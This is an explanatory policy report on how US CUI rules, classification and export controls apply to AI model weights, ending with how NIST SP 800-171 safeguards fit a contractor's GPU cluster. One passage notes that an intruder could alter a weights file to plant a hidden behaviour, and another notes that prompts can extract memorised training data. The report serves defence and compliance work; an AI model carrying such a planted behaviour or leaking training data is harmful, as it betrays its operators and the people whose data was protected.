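# Protecting AI model weights without classifying them: controlled unclassified information and export control

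## Model weights, classification and the protections short of it

The United States government can restrict sensitive information without classifying it. The Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) program requires agencies and their contractors to safeguard certain unclassified information. Export controls require the holder of a sensitive item to get the government's permission before sending it abroad or sharing it with certain foreign nationals. Both predate today's AI industry but are now relevant to model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Weights are among the most valuable files an AI developer owns, and officials have come to treat the theft of the most advanced ones as a national security risk. Anyone responsible for weights has to determine which regime, if either, covers them and how much security it provides.

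### What weights are, and why theft is final

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on its input. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian and dual-use (civilian and military) items, explains in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) how developers build one. They first design the architecture, meaning the operations and their arrangement, and write it as computer code. At that stage the model's outputs are close to meaningless. Developers then train the model by feeding it large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the weights, which set how heavily the results of particular operations count. The outputs improve as training continues.

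Most of what the developer paid for ends up in the weights. Architectures and supporting code are often public, and where they are not, a competitor may find it easier to reverse-engineer them than to train new weights. In a study of how to secure weights against theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost but still needs chips to run the model, at a cost RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, but an engineer can memorise it, and the thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

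Ordinary customers never receive the weights. The company runs the model on its own machines, sees the requests that come in, and can refuse them or close a customer's account. Someone with a stolen copy can run the model without that monitoring or those restrictions.

A company whose weights are stolen cannot get the copy back or cancel it like a leaked password, because the stolen file keeps working. BIS relied on this point when it justified controlling weights, noting that a thief can copy them and send them anywhere in the world at once. The owner may not notice the theft, because an advanced intruder can copy the file and leave the original untouched, as SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024. By then RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. Penalties may deter later thefts but cannot recover the file.

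Two features of weights make them easier to protect. Frontier weights, those of the most capable models of the day, run to terabytes, so a large outbound copy is easier to spot and stop than a stolen document. They are also a single object that an owner can locate and label. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts this with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which sit in code, documents and people's memories, and which an employee can give away in a brief conversation. This applies only to closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights, because guarding any particular copy is pointless after publication.

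### What classification demands

Classified information is information whose disclosure the government judges would damage national security. The main rules come from *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009), whose text the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives publishes; the Atomic Energy Act covers certain nuclear information separately. Under the order, four conditions must hold before anyone classifies anything:

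- The person classifying must have original classification authority. The President, the Vice President and agency heads have it, as do officials to whom they delegate it in writing.
- The government must own or control the information, or the information must be the product of work by or for the government.
- The information must fall into one of eight categories. For weights the likeliest is scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, though the category for weapons of mass destruction could fit some models.
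- The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. A contractor cannot classify its own work. If it produces something it believes needs classifying, it must protect the material and promptly pass it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.

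Classifying model weights restricts who can handle them and where they can be kept. Everyone who handles them needs a reason to know that particular material and a clearance, which is a government finding, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information. The computers that hold the weights must be in facilities and on networks that the government has approved for the purpose. A small research team inside an agency can work under these rules, but a company that sells a model to the public would struggle to, because, as RAND observes, commercial use normally requires the model to be available online, which limits how isolated those computers can be.

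Agencies have their own reasons not to classify model weights. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified, and nobody may use classification to restrain competition. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump also directed defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced commercial models without delay. Classifying the weights could make this harder, because few people would have the clearance to handle them.

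For private developers the second condition matters most, because weights that a company trained with its own money and data do not obviously meet it. Federal policy towards such models has so far been largely voluntary. NSPM-11 offers help with personnel vetting and data-centre security to "willing" companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that asks developers to let the government examine certain models before release but does not require licensing. The paper also mentions one much firmer step, the administration's requirement that the AI company Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

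### A duty to safeguard and a duty to ask

The CUI program began as an attempt to standardize the labels that agencies had invented for unclassified material they wanted to keep from the public. By the government's count, more than 100 such labels were in use, according to *“Controlled Unclassified Information” Is Coming* (2015), from the Federation of American Scientists. President George W. Bush ordered a common system in 2005, but the effort failed. President Obama tried again with an executive order in 2010, and the regulation that now governs the program, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* in the Code of Federal Regulations, followed in 2016.

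Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or holds and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. The Information Security Oversight Office must approve each category of CUI and list it in a public registry, so an agency cannot create a category on its own. The main practical distinction is between CUI Basic, which follows one uniform set of handling rules, and CUI Specified, for which the underlying law sets specific rules.

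The regulation binds agencies directly and companies through contracts, grants and other agreements. It requires them to keep the information in a controlled space, share it only for a lawful government purpose, and, on a contractor's own computers, meet a federal list of security requirements known as NIST SP 800-171. The program does not require staff to hold a clearance. Unlike a classification marking, the label does not by itself exempt a document from release under the Freedom of Information Act.

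Export control instead requires the owner to find out whether a transfer needs the government's permission and, if so, to get it first. This does not create a general duty to secure the item.

Export controls and CUI security requirements can both apply to the same file, and meeting one does not satisfy the other. A company that leaves export-controlled weights on a badly secured server in Virginia and sends them to nobody has exported nothing, so it needs no licence. But if those weights are also CUI and the company holds them under a contract with the usual security terms, it is in breach of the contract. Conversely, a contractor may meet every security requirement for its computers and still break export law by showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague without the required licence.

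Export control can also impose security requirements, because permission to export often comes with conditions. When an application calls for a technology control plan, BIS looks for physical security, information security and personnel screening in the plan. The January 2025 export rule went further and set security conditions for storing advanced weights in riskier countries. An owner takes on these obligations only by applying for a licence or relying on an exemption from one. An owner who keeps the weights in the United States and lets only Americans work on them may never have to satisfy these conditions.

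### The vocabulary of export control

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use items. Under BIS's *Part 734*, an owner first determines whether the item or activity is subject to the EAR.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, so sending a file to a server in Frankfurt can count as much as mailing a hard drive there. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which BIS calls a deemed export. Releasing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, is not a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person learns controlled technology by inspecting an item or hears it in conversation.

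Export controls do not treat US citizens, green-card holders or certain protected persons, such as refugees, as foreign. For anyone else, according to BIS's guidance to employers, a company needs a licence only if it would need one to export the same item to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company may therefore need a licence for one engineer but not for another doing the same work.

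An item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) largely determines which destinations need a licence. BIS gives an ECCN to each class of controlled goods, software or technology. For instance, ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models under the January 2025 rule commonly known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS formally repealed that rule in November 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) describes the repeal for investors. A licence exception is a standing permission to make certain exports without applying for a licence, if the exporter meets its terms.

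### RAND's five security levels

Complying with either regime does not show which attackers the weights are safe from. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
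| SL2 | Most professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. The scale also includes the legal tiers. RAND lists NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent among the measures for SL3, and its measures for SL5 include protection equal to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, the tier for closely held intelligence. CUI safeguards alone do not deliver SL3, because the NIST list is one of about forty entries at that level, on top of everything in SL1 and SL2.

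RAND offered the levels as a guide for calibrating security, not as a compliance standard, and considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. The experts largely agreed about the lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously slow a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Three sets of weights

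How these rules fall on a particular file depends on where it came from. Three invented cases cover most of the ground.

Weights A belong to a model that scientists at a national laboratory trained on an agency's data. Such models are a realistic prospect. NSPM-11 allows national security agencies to develop their own AI where commercial products are unsuitable, and it directs the Secretary of Energy to develop AI capabilities for national security missions through a program called the Genesis Mission. The government is involved in every stage of the work, and classification is at least possible.

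Weights B began as a contractor's commercial model, which the contractor then fine-tuned (trained further) on CUI that an agency supplied. NSPM-11 also expressly permits customised commercial systems. The finished weights reflect both the company's original work and the government's data, and it is unclear whether the restrictions on the data carry over to the weights.

Weights C come from a company's own frontier model, trained without government data or a government contract. The CUI regulation excludes information that a private body keeps on its own systems and that neither came from the government nor was created or held for it. That leaves export control, which applies when the weights are transferred. A foreign intelligence service may well want C most of the three files, yet C's owner has the fewest federal duties to secure its file at home.

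## Deciding whether a set of weights can be controlled unclassified information

An agency cannot make model weights CUI just by deciding that they are sensitive. This limit exists because the CUI program was created to replace restrictions that agencies had invented for themselves. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which runs the program for the National Archives, concluded that this patchwork protected some sensitive information badly and needlessly delayed sharing. In the preamble to the 2016 rule implementing President Obama's 2010 Executive Order 13556, ISOO (2016) explained that the program gives agencies no new power to control information. That power comes from laws, regulations and government-wide policies. An agency that cannot point to one of these may not restrict unclassified information, even if it is a law enforcement agency with sensitive investigative files.

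But ISOO refused to lower the security requirements for information that does qualify. A few commenters, mostly universities and research organisations, had objected that the requirements would cost them too much, because they had set up their computer systems for open sharing. ISOO reasoned that the government's duty to protect information continues after it gives that information to someone else.

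### Three questions

Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR 2002.4), unclassified information is CUI only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

1. Did the government create the information, or does it possess it? Information that someone else creates or possesses for the government also counts.
2. Does a law, regulation or government-wide policy require agencies to control this kind of information, or specifically permit them to?
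3. Does the information fit a category in the CUI Registry, the National Archives' public list?

The format of model weights doesn't prevent them from being controlled unclassified information. The regulation's definition of a document includes electronic data compilations and materials used in data processing, so a multi-terabyte file of numbers can qualify.

The second question is harder to answer with a yes. Indirect wording in a statute can be enough, such as a clause that exempts certain information from disclosure or states that an agency "may" release it, but an agency head's general authority to make decisions and assess risks is not. If an official tests a model and concludes that its weights would help a hostile state, that conclusion might support classification, but it does not make the weights CUI.

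If an agency wants to rely on a law that the Registry does not yet list, its senior CUI official must submit that law to ISOO.

### How a company's own weights could qualify

Weights that a company trained for itself normally fail the first question. ISOO revised the definition in 2016 to make this clearer, and agreed with commenters that contracts should not include CUI terms when the work involves no CUI. The same is true when an agency buys access to a commercial model, because the company keeps the weights for its own business.

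A contract to develop a model, by contrast, supplies the link to the government. The standard cybersecurity clause in defence contracts (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022) applies to "covered defense information". This includes information that a contractor develops, uses or stores in support of the contract, so weights trained to order could fall within it. However, the information must also be controlled technical information or something else in the Registry that requires protection, so the other two questions still have to be answered.

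A company can also create the link by giving an agency a copy of its weights for testing, or to run on the agency's own network. The agency then possesses that copy and may have to treat it as CUI. The status of the company's original is slightly less clear, because the regulation's exclusion for information on a company's own systems depends partly on whether an agency possesses that information, and an agency now possesses an identical file. ISOO's preamble supports leaving the original outside the CUI program, because it excludes information that a company generates itself and does not hold for the government. It would also be odd if sending a trade secret to a regulator brought a business's own copy under federal handling rules, as the opposite reading implies.

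Training on CUI is the third possible way in, and the least settled.

### Looking for weights in the Registry

The National Archives' *CUI Registry* lists more than 120 categories, from ammonium nitrate to witness protection, but none names AI or model weights. As of June 2026, the latest entry in its change log was from September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Most categories describe a subject rather than a type of file, so weights could still fall into one because of what they contain or what the model is for. Four categories come closest to covering weights.

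**Controlled technical information** is the category that best fits a military model. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page defines it as technical information with a military or space application that is subject to controls on its access, use or release. The page includes data sets, source code and executable code among its examples. It does not list weights, but they resemble data sets in form and, like executable code, help determine what a computer does. The case for including a model trained to identify submarines from sonar recordings would be strong. It would be weaker for a general-purpose model that the Pentagon also uses, since nearly any capable model has some military application. The category excludes information that is lawfully available to the public without restrictions, so published weights cannot qualify.

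**Export-controlled information** also has its own CUI category. Some commenters on the 2016 rule wanted ISOO to leave it out of the program because export law already sets detailed requirements and penalties, but ISOO replied that the executive order did not allow this. An agency that holds export-controlled weights may therefore have to handle them as CUI too. A private company's weights can be subject to export controls without any government involvement, and in that case they are not CUI. ECCN 4E091, the now-repealed export classification for frontier weights, would have given agencies a clear reason to place their own copies in this category. Agencies would now need to find another export control that applies.

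**Unclassified controlled nuclear information** is narrower. Under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), it consists of certain design and security information about nuclear facilities, materials and weapons. Model weights would qualify only if they contained such protected information, which is plausible if a laboratory trained the model on security plans for its reactors. Being able to answer questions about physics is not enough.

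**General proprietary business information** is a category that protects business information the government holds. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for it lists trade secrets, product research and development, and future product designs, which seem to describe frontier weights. The category could cover the copy of the weights that a company delivers to an agency for testing, if one of the laws listed under the category applies. It does not extend the program to the company's own servers.

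More specialised Registry categories, such as those for health information and information system vulnerabilities, could matter for particular models. An agency that trains a model on its own network weaknesses should check the vulnerabilities category before considering whether the weights count as technical information.

### Designating and marking

Designating information as CUI means determining that a specific item falls into a Registry category. An executive branch agency must make or approve that determination. Contractors often apply the markings, but on the agency's instructions. In September 2026 guidance, ISOO (2026) told agencies that for any contract requiring access to CUI, they must identify the CUI they supply and give the prime contractor a process for identifying any CUI it develops. A contractor that trains a model for an agency should ask for that process before training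 starts.

Information that qualifies as CUI is subject to the handling rules even if nobody has marked it. Designating information as CUI when it does not qualify is a violation too, because the regulation treats this as misuse of CUI. In *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) raised concerns about how parts of the Pentagon mark their CUI.

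Anyone authorised to hold the information can challenge its status, anonymously if they wish, but must keep protecting it until the agency decides. A contractor that thinks an agency has put CUI terms in a contract by mistake can object through the normal contracting process.

Marking a weights file is simple. A document carries a banner with the word "CUI" or "CONTROLLED" and shows which agency designated it. When the quantity or nature of the information makes it impractical to mark each item, the regulation allows other clear notices, such as a warning screen at login or a user access agreement. Either would suit a cluster that stores a model as thousands of separate files.

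The category also determines whether the weights are CUI Basic, under the program's uniform rules, or CUI Specified, under the rules of a particular law. The Basic rules fill any gaps in that law. Specified controls are often stricter than Basic ones, but they may just be different. Controlled technical information is always Specified, while the export-controlled, nuclear and proprietary categories can be either, depending on which law applies. An agency that wants a company to protect CUI Basic more than the standard rules require must get the company's agreement, usually in the contract.

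### Who may see it, and for how long

Under the program, agencies should allow access to CUI Basic when it serves a lawful government purpose and no other rule forbids it. One commenter on the proposed rule asked whether only certain people could hold CUI, such as US citizens or people with clearances. ISOO declined to set a general restriction.

An agency that wants to keep foreign nationals away from a set of weights therefore needs a specific basis. Export law may provide one. The agency can also apply a limited dissemination control from the approved list in the Registry, such as NOFORN ("no foreign dissemination"). Only the agency that designated the information may apply such a control, and a contractor that wants to add one must ask that agency for permission. If the holder still has significant doubt after checking the agency's policy, it should leave the control off.

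When an agency shares CUI outside government, it normally does so under a written agreement that binds the recipient to protect it. If the agency's mission requires it to share CUI but it cannot get an agreement, it must tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protection. That is a weak safeguard for model weights, which work equally well for anyone who has a copy.

Agencies should lift the controls as soon as practicable once the information no longer needs them. The regulation calls for a date or event for lifting them where feasible, and ISOO's September 2026 guidance calls for one on all CUI. This approach suits weights because a model's value falls as better ones appear, although nobody can predict the pace precisely. An event must be one that any authorised holder can foresee and verify, such as the developer's planned publication of the weights.

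Controls can also end when the law behind them changes. If an export rule is the only reason that weights are CUI, repealing it removes the basis for the designation. Unauthorised disclosure does not end the controls under the regulation, so an agency would still have to protect its own copy of weights that a thief had posted online. The regulation also bars agencies from lifting the controls to avoid accountability for a leak.

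When someone requests the weights under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency must decide from their content, not their CUI marking, whether one of the Act's exemptions applies. The agency also may not cite the Act as its authority for designating information as CUI, which prevents circular reasoning. For weights that a company supplied in confidence, the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information is the obvious candidate. A government laboratory's weights would be harder to withhold on that ground, and the agency might need a separate statute that forbids disclosure, such as the one that protects nuclear information. Releasing a file to one requester does not automatically end the agency's duty to control it.

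### The March 2026 notice on AI

ISOO issued its main guidance on AI, Notice 2026-01, on 30 March 2026. The notice prohibits agency staff from entering CUI or classified information into AI systems that connect to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments that do not meet the relevant security standards (ISOO, 2026). It also advises agencies to update their policies and to bring their technology, security and CUI officials together before allowing such information on any AI system.

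The notice also defines an "open" system as one that can learn from the information it receives and may change its outputs or internal parameters as a result. A "closed" system stays the same until its developers or administrators change it. An "asymmetric" system takes in outside information but does not pass on what its users provide. In AI, "open" and "closed" usually refer to whether the developer has published the weights, but under the notice a closed-weight commercial chatbot that learns from its users would be an open system.

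All of this concerns what people put into AI systems. ISOO came close to the question of weights when it described open systems, because it recognised that new information can change a model's internal parameters, which include its weights. But it did not mention weights as something to protect, and did not address whether a model trained on CUI becomes CUI. As of 4 December 2026, this was the only notice on ISOO's list with "artificial intelligence" in its title. The September guidance mentions AI only as one of the government functions that the program should support.

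### Whether weights inherit the status of their training data

The CUI regulation contains no rule that weights fine-tuned on CUI are themselves CUI, though some practitioners treat this as obvious. Precision Federal, a vendor of AI services for government, tells customers that such weights "inherit the CUI sensitivity". On this view, the customer must store, move and run the model only on systems suitable for CUI. That may be sensible advice, but it is an inference from how models work.

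The best argument that weights can be controlled unclassified information (CUI) is that language models memorise some passages from their training data. Researchers have recovered such passages word for word by giving models the right prompts, and someone who holds the weights can keep trying indefinitely, without a company watching for suspicious requests. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton School, points out that a model trained on sensitive information may also base its answers on that information without repeating it directly. This matters because the CUI rules continue to apply when someone incorporates, restates or paraphrases controlled information in a new document.

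A model might also be more sensitive than any of the documents used to train it. The Department of Defense training course *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* (2026) teaches that aggregating unclassified data can make it more sensitive, or even classified. Similarly, a model trained on ten thousand maintenance reports might reveal a weakness that no single report discloses. But the CUI regulation has no general rule that aggregation creates CUI, so an agency would still need a law and a category that covered the result.

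The argument against inheritance is that the regulation protects information, and weights are not a copy of the training data. Training spreads the influence of each document across a very large number of values, and much of the original text cannot be recovered. An analyst who reads controlled reports and later writes an unrelated memo has not produced a controlled memo, even though the reports made the analyst better at the job. A model that learned only the format of an agency's forms from CUI records is in a similar position. Automatic inheritance would also let one controlled document restrict an enormous file otherwise unrelated to it, and ISOO has repeatedly warned agencies against applying controls too broadly.

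Both arguments lead to the factual question of whether someone can recover controlled information from these particular weights. If someone can, the case for treating the whole file as CUI is strong, because nobody can reliably mark only the sensitive parameters in a model the way an agency can mark only the sensitive paragraphs in an ordinary document. If nothing controlled is recoverable, the case for inheritance is weak. But this is difficult to prove, since a failed attempt to extract training data shows only that one set of methods did not work.

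The Air Force JAG Corps' *Large Language Models* urges military attorneys to check whether a provider uses their prompts for training, because they must protect CUI. That advice assumes that training can expose controlled information, but it is not a ruling on the legal status of the resulting weights.

Developers can sometimes keep CUI out of a model's weights by storing it in a separate database that the model consults when it answers a question. Some fine-tuning methods also leave the original weights unchanged and store what the model learns in a much smaller additional file. The developer can protect that file as CUI and continue to use the original model elsewhere.

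### Applying the test to weights A, B and C

The three invented cases come out differently.

| Question | Weights A: a national laboratory's model | Weights B: a contractor's model fine-tuned on CUI | Weights C: a company's own frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a link to the government? | Yes | Yes for the fine-tuned version, no for the original | No |
| Does a law require or permit control? | Depends on the data and the model's purpose | Yes for the training data, unclear for the weights | Makes no difference without a government link |
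| Does a Registry category fit? | Possibly nuclear, export-controlled or technical information | Possibly the same category as the data | Makes no difference without a government link |
| Are the weights CUI? | Only if a law and a category apply | Unsettled | No |

C is the easiest case. Value is not part of the test, even though C's weights may be more valuable than the other two sets combined. If the company gives an agency a copy, that copy may become CUI, but the original stays outside the program. To place CUI requirements on the original, the government would need either a change in the rules or an agreement under which the company holds the weights on the government's behalf.

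A has the clearest link to the government but could still fail to qualify as CUI. If the laboratory trained it on protected information about reactor security, the nuclear category is a strong candidate, and classification may be necessary if the model reveals weapons secrets. If the laboratory used published climate data, there may be no suitable category, and A would then be what the regulation calls "uncontrolled unclassified information". Ordinary federal information security law would still apply, but the agency could not add CUI controls merely because the model was powerful.

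For B, the contractor should get the agency's decision in writing, ideally before training. The agency needs to state whether it regards the fine-tuned weights as CUI, under which category, and whether the same answer applies to intermediate copies saved during training. It should also confirm that the original commercial model remains outside the contract's CUI terms. If the contractor has already trained the model and has no answer, the cautious course is to keep the fine-tuned weights on the same protected systems as the data until the agency decides.

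## Applying the required safeguards to a computing cluster

Suppose the agency behind weights B, a branch of the Pentagon, has confirmed in writing that the fine-tuned weights are CUI. The contractor keeps them on a cluster of a few hundred servers, which also serves the finished model to military users. Each server has eight GPUs (also called accelerators), the chips that do the arithmetic of training and running a model. The contractor first has to establish which federal security standard applies to the cluster, because the government has one for its own systems and another for contractors' systems.

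### Federal systems and contractors' systems

Under the CUI regulation, a system is federal if an agency uses or operates it, or if a contractor does so on the agency's behalf, regardless of who owns the hardware. A contractor acts on the agency's behalf if the purpose of the arrangement is to handle federal information, but not if that handling is incidental to supplying a product or service.

Federal systems follow SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The legal news site JD Supra describes it as more rigorous than SP 800-171, the list for contractors' own systems. The contractor with weights B holds CUI in order to supply a model, so SP 800-171 applies. If the agency hired the company to run an agency computing service, the cluster would probably count as a federal system. The standard defence clause, *Safeguarding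 Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), makes the same distinction and leaves the requirements for systems operated on the government's behalf to other contract terms.

A government-owned, contractor-run laboratory will usually fall under the federal rules, because the contractor is hired to operate the laboratory's computers for the government. Weights A, the national laboratory's model, would then come under SP 800-53 and the department's own orders. This follows from the regulation's general test, but the laboratory's operating contract ultimately determines which rules apply. Any systems that serve only the operating company's private business could fall outside the federal rules.

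### The requirements in SP 800-171

NIST built SP 800-171 from the SP 800-53 controls for systems of moderate sensitivity. It removed the controls that only a government body would need and those that do little to protect confidentiality. Revision 2 has 110 requirements in 14 families. Access control is the largest family, with 22 requirements, followed by system and communications protection with 16 and identification and authentication with 11. The other families are awareness and training, audit and accountability, configuration management, incident response, maintenance, media protection, personnel security, physical protection, risk assessment, security assessment, and system and information integrity.

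Most of the requirements are a single sentence. One tells the contractor to limit unsuccessful login attempts, for example, without giving a number.

NIST replaced this edition in May 2024 with Revision 3 of *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024). Revision 3 has 97 requirements in 17 families, according to Petronella Technology Group's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained*. The added families are planning, system and services acquisition, and supply chain risk management. NIST consolidated some controls into requirements with several parts, as the legal publisher Mondaq notes, so the lower total does not mean less work. Revision 3 also lets the agency set values that Revision 2 left to the contractor, such as how many failed logins lock an account.

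Defence contracts still require Revision 2 of the NIST standard. The safeguarding clause in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) specifies that revision. This July memo from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, changes the terms of defence contracts without a full rulemaking. A later version was circulating by September, but the changes described in Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* do not include a move to the newer revision. A contractor could therefore build its cluster to NIST's current revision and still have to show an assessor how it meets Revision 2.

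SP 800-171 emphasises confidentiality, which leaves a gap for AI. It requires contractors to patch flaws, scan for malicious code and control changes to their systems, but not to check that a weights file is the same one that came out of training. An intruder who altered the weights to give the model a hidden behaviour might therefore not break any file-access rule that the contractor monitors.

### What SP 800-172 adds against state attackers

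NIST wrote a separate set of enhanced requirements, SP 800-172, for CUI that belongs to a critical program or a high value asset. The law firm Wiley's alert *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) explains that these requirements address "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers, typically states, who may stay inside a network for months.

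SP 800-171 mostly tries to keep intruders out. The enhanced set assumes that some will get in, and tries to limit what they can do and to find them sooner. The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 already included these measures:

- Two authorised people must approve critical or sensitive operations. On the cluster, that could cover any export of the weights from protected storage.
- Only equipment that the organisation owns, provides or issues may connect.
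- A security operations centre works around the clock, and an incident team can deploy within 24 hours.
- Staff search their own systems for intruders who have triggered no alarm.
- The organisation isolates sensitive components, and may plant decoys to mislead an intruder.
- Hardware or cryptographic checks confirm that critical software is genuine before it runs.

The two-person rule probably matters most for weights. Few people have a good reason to move the complete file, so the rule would rarely interrupt daily work, and a thief who had taken over one administrator's account would still need a second administrator's account.

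The enhanced requirements don't apply automatically. Agencies choose from the list in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross 2026) according to their missions and risk assessments, and Pillitteri and Ross do not expect any agency to select every requirement. This third revision replaced the 2021 edition in May 2026, but at the time of publication the Pentagon had not yet adopted it into CMMC, its scheme for checking contractors. Unless the contract for weights B invokes the enhanced requirements, the contractor has to meet only the ordinary ones, even if the agency privately considers the model a likely target for a foreign intelligence service.

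### Drawing the boundary

SP 800-171 applies to the components that process, store or transmit CUI and to those that protect them. A contractor can keep the rest of its business out of scope by isolating these components in a separate part of the network. For an archive of documents, the isolated part might contain one file server and a few laptops.

During fine-tuning, every server working on the job holds some or all of the model's weights in memory. The job also regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete intermediate copies, to shared storage, and engineers may load a checkpoint on another machine to test it. The safeguards must therefore also cover the shared storage, test machines, backups and the scheduler that assigns jobs to servers, as well as the login and logging systems that protect them. If the company also trains commercial models on the same hardware, it must either separate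 that work or bring it under the federal requirements.

Keeping the weight changes from fine-tuning in an add-on file, separate from the base model, reduces the amount of CUI on disk. It helps less on the serving machines, which have to load both files to answer a question.

Engineers' laptops can stay outside the security boundary if they never receive the weights. With a virtual desktop, the engineer works on a remote machine inside the boundary, and the laptop only sends keystrokes and mouse movements and receives an image of the screen. A proposed government-wide contract rule, discussed below, would expressly exclude laptops used this way. Virtual desktops suit weights unusually well because nobody needs to view the weights to work on a model, and a terabyte of them is too much to copy by photographing a screen.

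It is harder to decide which safeguards model outputs need. If a user can prompt weights B to reveal controlled information, some of the outputs may themselves be CUI, and the devices that receive them would then need protection too. SP 800-171 has no rule specific to files that can generate more controlled information. The simplest solution is to serve the model only to users on the agency's own network, where federal rules already apply.

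### Access and login

Many of the access requirements apply directly to a computing cluster. The contractor must admit only authorised users and give each only the privileges their job needs. It must also divide duties so that no one person can do serious harm alone, and route remote connections through access control points it manages.

A person can use a model without being able to open the weights file, and an engineer can submit a job that runs on the weights without having permission to download them. Documents cannot be protected this way, because anyone who can read a document can take away its contents. SP 800-171 does not spell out the distinction between using weights and reading them, but its least-privilege requirement supports it. A contractor that gave its whole research team read access to the checkpoint directory for convenience would struggle to defend that choice.

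Revision 2 requires multifactor authentication for logins, meaning two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a hardware token. Administrators need it for local and network logins, and ordinary users need it for network logins. Few companies would find this difficult, but most of what reads weights on a cluster is software. A job that restarts automatically cannot present a hardware token, so it relies on a stored key or certificate. Anyone who steals that credential can read the weights without passing the multifactor check.

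Revision 2 partly covers this by requiring the contractor to identify and authenticate programs and devices as well as people, but it doesn't specify how. Credentials that expire within minutes and work only from one server would be a sensible choice. Giving dozens of jobs one permanent shared account would be a poor choice, and would also make it difficult to meet the audit requirement to trace actions to an individual.

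Revision 2's network rules also help, because they require contractors to block traffic by default and allow only what they have approved. They do not limit how much data may leave through an approved connection, though a cap would be an obvious defence for a file as large as the weights. The connection that serves users needs to carry only text, or perhaps images, so the contractor could cap it far below the rate a thief would need to send out the weights.

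### Encryption, and weights in use

When a contractor relies on encryption to keep CUI confidential, Revision 2 requires a validated cryptographic module. An accredited laboratory must have tested that particular module, and a government validation program must have certified it, even if the algorithm it uses is sound.

CUI in transit needs encryption unless physical safeguards protect it. This exception is important for a cluster because its GPUs constantly exchange data over a dedicated high-speed network. Encrypting those links with validated modules may slow the work, or the hardware may not support it. A contractor whose cables all run inside one locked room can argue that the room protects them. That argument fails if the cables run to another building across ground the contractor does not control.

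Weights on disk are simpler to protect. The contractor must protect the confidentiality of CUI at rest, and usually does this by encrypting the storage so that someone who steals a drive can't read the weights.

The required safeguards fit model weights worst while the model is running. Accelerators do arithmetic on the actual values of the weights, so the server decrypts the file and loads it into their memory. A model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 800 gigabytes, which a server might divide among eight accelerators. While a person opens a document for a few minutes, a popular model may stay in memory for weeks because unloading it would interrupt the service.

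SP 800-171 treats information at rest as information in storage, not in active use, so its at-rest requirement does not clearly cover the copy of the weights in an accelerator's memory. However, the Department of War's text of the defence clause defines "media" broadly enough to include "large-scale integration memory chips" that hold covered information. On a literal reading, the contractor must therefore control an accelerator's memory as media, but is not explicitly required to encrypt its contents. The drafters were presumably thinking of portable chips and hard drives.

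A contractor can meet every encryption requirement and still keep a readable copy of the weights in every server that runs the model. Encryption at rest does not protect the weights from an intruder who controls one of those servers, so the contractor has to rely on access control, monitoring and network limits. Revision 2 also requires contractors to prevent unintended transfer of information through shared resources, which on a cluster means clearing accelerator memory before another customer's job uses the chip.

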